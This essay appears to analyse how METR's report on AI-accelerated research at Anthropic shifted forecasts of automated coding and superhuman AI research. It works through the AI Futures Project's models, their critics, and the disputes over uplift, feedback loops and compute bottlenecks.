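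The companies also decide what the public learns, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever, and investors like fast progress. But reporting a doubling also meant crossing a threshold in the company's own safety policy, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. In August its public statement was more cautious than its private one, so its numbers are not simply advertising.

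METR depends on this goodwill. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and Anthropic cancelled one planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the remaining information.

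## How forecasters turn the gap into dates

METR's report moved forecast dates because several forecasters already had models that take a speed-up as an input. Of these forecasters, the AI Futures Project has documented its models most fully. Since April 2025 it has published two methods and three updates, and its forecast dates for automated coding have moved years later and then years earlier.

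### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Co-author Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen many warnings about AI takeover but no plausible scenario that followed events all the way through. The story was based on a forecast for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the AC. One of the methods used to make that forecast was called "benchmarks and gaps".

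The forecaster first picks a hard benchmark and extrapolates scores to find the date when models will master it. The benchmark was RE-Bench, a METR set of machine-learning engineering problems that take experts up to a day. The forecaster then lists what a model with a top score would still lack. It might fail on longer tasks or larger codebases, need someone to supply feedback, struggle to handle several projects at once, or cost too much. Each missing ability gets an estimate in months, and

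date of the coder = date of mastery + (sum of the gaps ÷ speed-up from AI)

If six gaps take four months each and AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, the coder arrives 16 months after models master the benchmark.

The uncertainty in each gap is lopsided, because a gap expected to last four months could last a year longer but not a year less. Suppose each gap has a median of four months and an 80% interval from one month to 16. With a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for such quantities, each gap averages 7.2 months. Six gaps in a row then take 43 months on average, compared with 24 months if you add up the medians. This skew is why a forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

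Unlike extrapolating a trend line, the method requires forecasters to state what a benchmark leaves out. But nobody had measured how long any of the gaps would take to close, so the forecast was based mostly on judgement.

The main published critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal. Titotal argued that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or fit existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that the AI 2027 model did neither. Much of the critique concerns the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, all future doublings together take only ten times as long as the next one, so the forecast date hardly depends on how good models are today.

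A calculation with a first doubling time of 4.5 months shows the problem.

| Time horizon today | Months to a work-month, constant doubling time | Months to a work-month, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 | 24 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 34 |
| 1 second | 86 | 39 |

If each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, a model whose horizon is 3,600 times shorter reaches the same point only 15 months later. The forecast therefore depends much more on this assumption than on the measurements.

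The forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they had never asked people to trust the model completely and that they also used other evidence. That is true of Lifland, whose own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more right. The reply doesn't justify the shape of the curve, though. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying that any precise date would add to false confidence, and recommended plans that would work across a wide range of dates.

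### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the list of gaps with a single chain of causes. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. What it learns improves the algorithms, which adds to effective compute, and the cycle starts again. In simplified form,

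growth rate of algorithms ∝ (research taste × experiments)^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the algorithmic efficiency reached so far. As in Whitfill's model, λ measures how much extra research speeds up discovery and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.

An AC supplies almost unlimited coding labour, but the company's stock of chips stays the same, so only the number of experiments changes. After that, taste matters more. In August, Lifland assumed the best researcher's taste makes experiments about four times as productive as the median researcher's. He had raised the figure from 3.7 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's experiment-selection test. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and once it passes the best human's, the company has a SAR and people no longer limit any step of the cycle.

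The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's November report challenged this assumption.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

A model built on effective compute needs an estimate of how much an AC would require. The original version based this estimate on METR's time horizon. Forecasters had to estimate what horizon an AC would have, and in December Kokotajlo chose three years at 80% reliability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of this method "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

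They therefore added two alternatives. One extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If an AC corresponded to a hundred times a leading company's present revenue, models would need another 30 points, or about two years at 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The revenue that would correspond to an AC is also a guess, because a company could earn a trillion dollars from assistants that still need programmers to supervise them.

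The third method, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028.

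| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The starting value matters far more, because an excess of 0.04 is more than four doublings behind an excess of 1. Kokotajlo treated the starting value of 1.04, which comes from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. That trial probably underestimated uplift.

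The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if employees always overstate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if their enthusiasm has grown along with the models.

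METR's May survey points to slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the excess over 1 doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the uplift would reach 20, an AC's level, in August 2028. But the same people forecast an uplift of only 2.5 for March 2027. If growth slowed that much, the excess would double every 20 months and the uplift would reach 20 in 2033. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and forecasts of AI progress have generally been too cautious, so I would not treat 2033 as likely. Still, the difference between 2028 and 2033 shows how much the date depends on a growth rate that forecasters know only from opinions.

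Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same date for an AC. He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results first, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose all the parameters himself and already had a settled view of how close automation is.

### How the dates moved

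The table gives the project's main forecasts. Since August they have been explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AI to take over coding and research, medians later | |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Less speed-up expected before full automation |
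| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons growing faster, Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027, 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April shift. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required of an AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings his forecast forward by a little over six months.

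These inputs give a date of mid-2028 only if the doubling time shrinks. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 11 more doublings, which at four months each would end in October 2029. To get there about 16 months earlier, the doublings must get shorter, either because each one is easier than the last or because AI speeds up the research. Titotal's objection to the old method therefore still applied to part of the new one.

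The August update also made some forecasts less extreme. Lifland and colleagues began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from new algorithms, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, found the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and the chance that synthetic training data would fall short.

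The project has also measured progress against its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Uplift was well behind the other measures in August, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. In November, however, the project calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift may have risen sharply in those three months, but a good part of the change is probably due to the two estimates measuring different things.

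### From a doubling to 1.7

From METR's estimate of a doubling, about 80% of it due to AI, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure fits a calculation in which AI gets 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The logarithmic scale makes sense because speed-ups multiply. On that scale, other causes account for a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 is about 2.

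Under Greenblatt's formula, this requires a labour uplift of about 3.7, much more than 1.7. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, that requires a coding uplift of 3.7², or almost 14.

Kokotajlo's August medians imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 in November, which the same two formulas convert into progress only 1.2 times as fast. Even his forecast, the most aggressive in the group, put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November at less than 4%. At his assumed growth rate, a coding uplift of 14 would reach 20 in only about three months.

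To update, Lifland and colleagues ran the model with the same parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those runs is February 2027. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth on average.

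Filtering is a standard way to bring new evidence into a simulation, but it assumes that at least some runs describe the world correctly. When fewer than one run in 25 fits the data, the model's structure may be wrong, in which case filtering only selects the runs with the most extreme parameters. Lifland and colleagues looked for such flaws and reached no strong conclusions.

They also tried simpler methods:

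| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

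Several of these methods leave out any further acceleration as AI improves, so their dates might be too late. But staff reports of uplift are probably too high, which would make the last method's dates too early.

### How much depends on one report

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest influence on their new dates, although outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind the report. The simpler methods offer less independent support than six rows suggest, because they also rely heavily on Anthropic's benchmark trend, its staff's opinions or its own ratings of automation.

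The speed-up due to AI depends on two numbers from METR, and outsiders can check only the first to any extent.

| Overall speed-up | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

With the all-developer estimate and half the credit for AI, the answer is 1.18, almost exactly what Kokotajlo's August medians imply, so his forecast would need no revision. Under METR's central figures, however, it was badly wrong. The case for a SAR in 2027 rather than 2028 or later therefore depends largely on METR's guess of 80%.

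The 80% figure could still be right. METR's team saw the evidence and had no financial stake in the answer. An outsider should give its judgement substantial weight, but perhaps not enough to move a forecast date by a year or more.

Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also complains that people are changing their dates in response to METR when they should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

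### The feedback loop

The date when AI becomes better than experts at everything depends on both when a SAR arrives and whether AI that improves AI keeps progress accelerating. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if the three links together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

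For example, suppose an improvement in models doubles research labour. If research effort grows as labour^0.55, as Greenblatt assumes, effort rises 1.46-fold. Suppose the improvement also uses up easy ideas, so the next one takes more effort. If the next one takes 1.3 times as much, it arrives 1.46/1.3 = 1.12 times as fast as the last. If this repeats many times, progress accelerates into an explosion. If the next one takes 1.6 times as much, it arrives 0.91 times as fast, and progress slows.

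Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. ECI scores rose by about as much as they ordinarily would in two years, while labour uplift at Anthropic went from small to large. He raises his estimate of the third link a little because METR thinks something other than AI also made progress easier in late 2025. He remains most doubtful about the second link because research effort also requires experiments.

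### What happens when chips run short

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a formula that covers everything from perfect substitutes to fixed proportions:

effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is positive, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, but when ρ is negative, the scarcer input caps effort however much the other grows. In the next table, compute is constant and only labour increases. The row for ρ = 0 uses the formula's limit as ρ approaches zero, where effort grows as the square root of labour.

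| ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Cotra's figures for Anthropic have algorithms improving two to three times as fast, with a labour uplift of about ten. Only the last row clearly conflicts with these figures, because in that row effort can't more than double, however much labour is added. The other three rows would look similar today, but with 100 times the labour, effort might be four times what it was or 30 times.

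METR's finding is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips, but it doesn't test the moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the loop "could still go either way".

Past data hasn't settled the value of ρ either. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from the staffing and compute of four leading AI companies. In their basic version, labour and compute were good substitutes. Their second version assumed that experiments near the frontier need more compute as frontier models grow, and they found that labour could then hardly replace compute. That assumption seems closer to how companies work, because a result from a tiny model may not hold in a large one. But researchers have a strong reason to invent experiments that need less compute when chips are short, and data from four companies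 over a few years can't show how far they would succeed.

Davidson raises another possible bottleneck. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the transformer, a company that can't enlarge its training runs will run out of them, however clever its AI researchers are. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but this one may take longer than a year to appear.

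Limits on compute determine whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating progress, but even a loop that fades could fit several years' progress into one and change the dates a great deal. Suppose compute caps total research effort at five times its old level. A company whose algorithms had been improving by 0.5 OOMs a year would at first improve them by up to 2.5 OOMs a year, enough to close a 6-OOM gap in about two years.

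### The case against 2027

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the step from a SAR to TED-AI is the part most people who forecast later dates dispute, and METR's report has no evidence about it. An AI that designs better networks might still lack the data it needs to master law, surgery or management. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% estimate for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the SAR date.

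He also doubts the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its frontier models. The calculation sets the gain from labour equal to the loss from compute:

7^0.55 × (remaining compute)^0.45 = 1

so the remaining compute is 7^(−0.55/0.45), or 9%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept this trade.

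OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, that gives an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was itself a capable coding model, and the 1.3 excludes what GPT-5.2 itself contributed. If GPT-5.2 alone had an uplift of 1.5, the total would be nearly 2, which is still far below seven.

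Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it as a frontier company, yet its newest models have caught up on public benchmarks. Its figures for automated research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive lead, DeepMind shouldn't have been able to catch up. This suggests that uplift hasn't been decisive so far, although DeepMind's enormous supply of chips might have made up for weaker internal models.

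Naam disputes an earlier step, the conversion of benchmark scores into task length. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario has models doing tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's data supports at 80% reliability, and 114 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

Greenblatt sees a far smaller gap. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than METR's by a factor of only two or three. On software tasks that are easy to check, horizons seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected four times. He therefore expects faster progress than before, whereas Naam, who starts from the tasks employees hand over, now expects slower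 progress. Both can be right about the tasks they describe, but an AC has to do the messy ones as well, so Naam's data is more relevant to that milestone, even if his ratios are too high.

Anthropic's forecast shows what can go wrong when a company extrapolates from what it sees internally. It predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction but argued that it was unlikely to come true. Early 2027 is now only weeks away, and no company has announced such a system.

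### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the inputs they dispute

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, puts his median date for full automation at 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil still sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

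Erdil first gave his main reasons for expecting late dates in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that each major new ability had taken a large increase in compute, that developers could afford only a few more such increases before growth slowed, and that extra research labour would achieve little without more compute for experiments. Progress in mathematics has weakened the first reason, because effective compute grew by only about two OOMs between Olympiad gold and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other two still look sound, because limits on chips and money will start to matter around 2028 and nobody has measured ρ.

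General forecasters have been cautious about acceleration too. In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters raised their probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms people on month-long projects. AI hasn't clearly met that condition, yet METR has already estimated Anthropic's speed-up at a factor of 2.9 in one analysis. If the higher estimates are right, acceleration came at a lower level of AI ability than these forecasters expected.

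| Forecaster | View | Input in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for AI better than any expert before 2029 | Accepts a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and a strong feedback loop |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% | How far to move on one report |
| Davidson | An explosion could go either way | How well labour replaces experiment compute |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely | AI's share of the speed-up, and the step from SAR to TED-AI |
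| Naam | Current forecasts far too early | The length of real tasks that AI can do |
| Erdil | 20% before 2029, full automation around 2040 | Compute per new ability, and compute for experiments |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than the 13 years between their dates suggest, because full automation requires far more than an AI that outthinks experts. Kokotajlo's probability for the event they both put odds on is only about two and a half times Erdil's, or slightly more. Erdil also expects substantial progress next year, with AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
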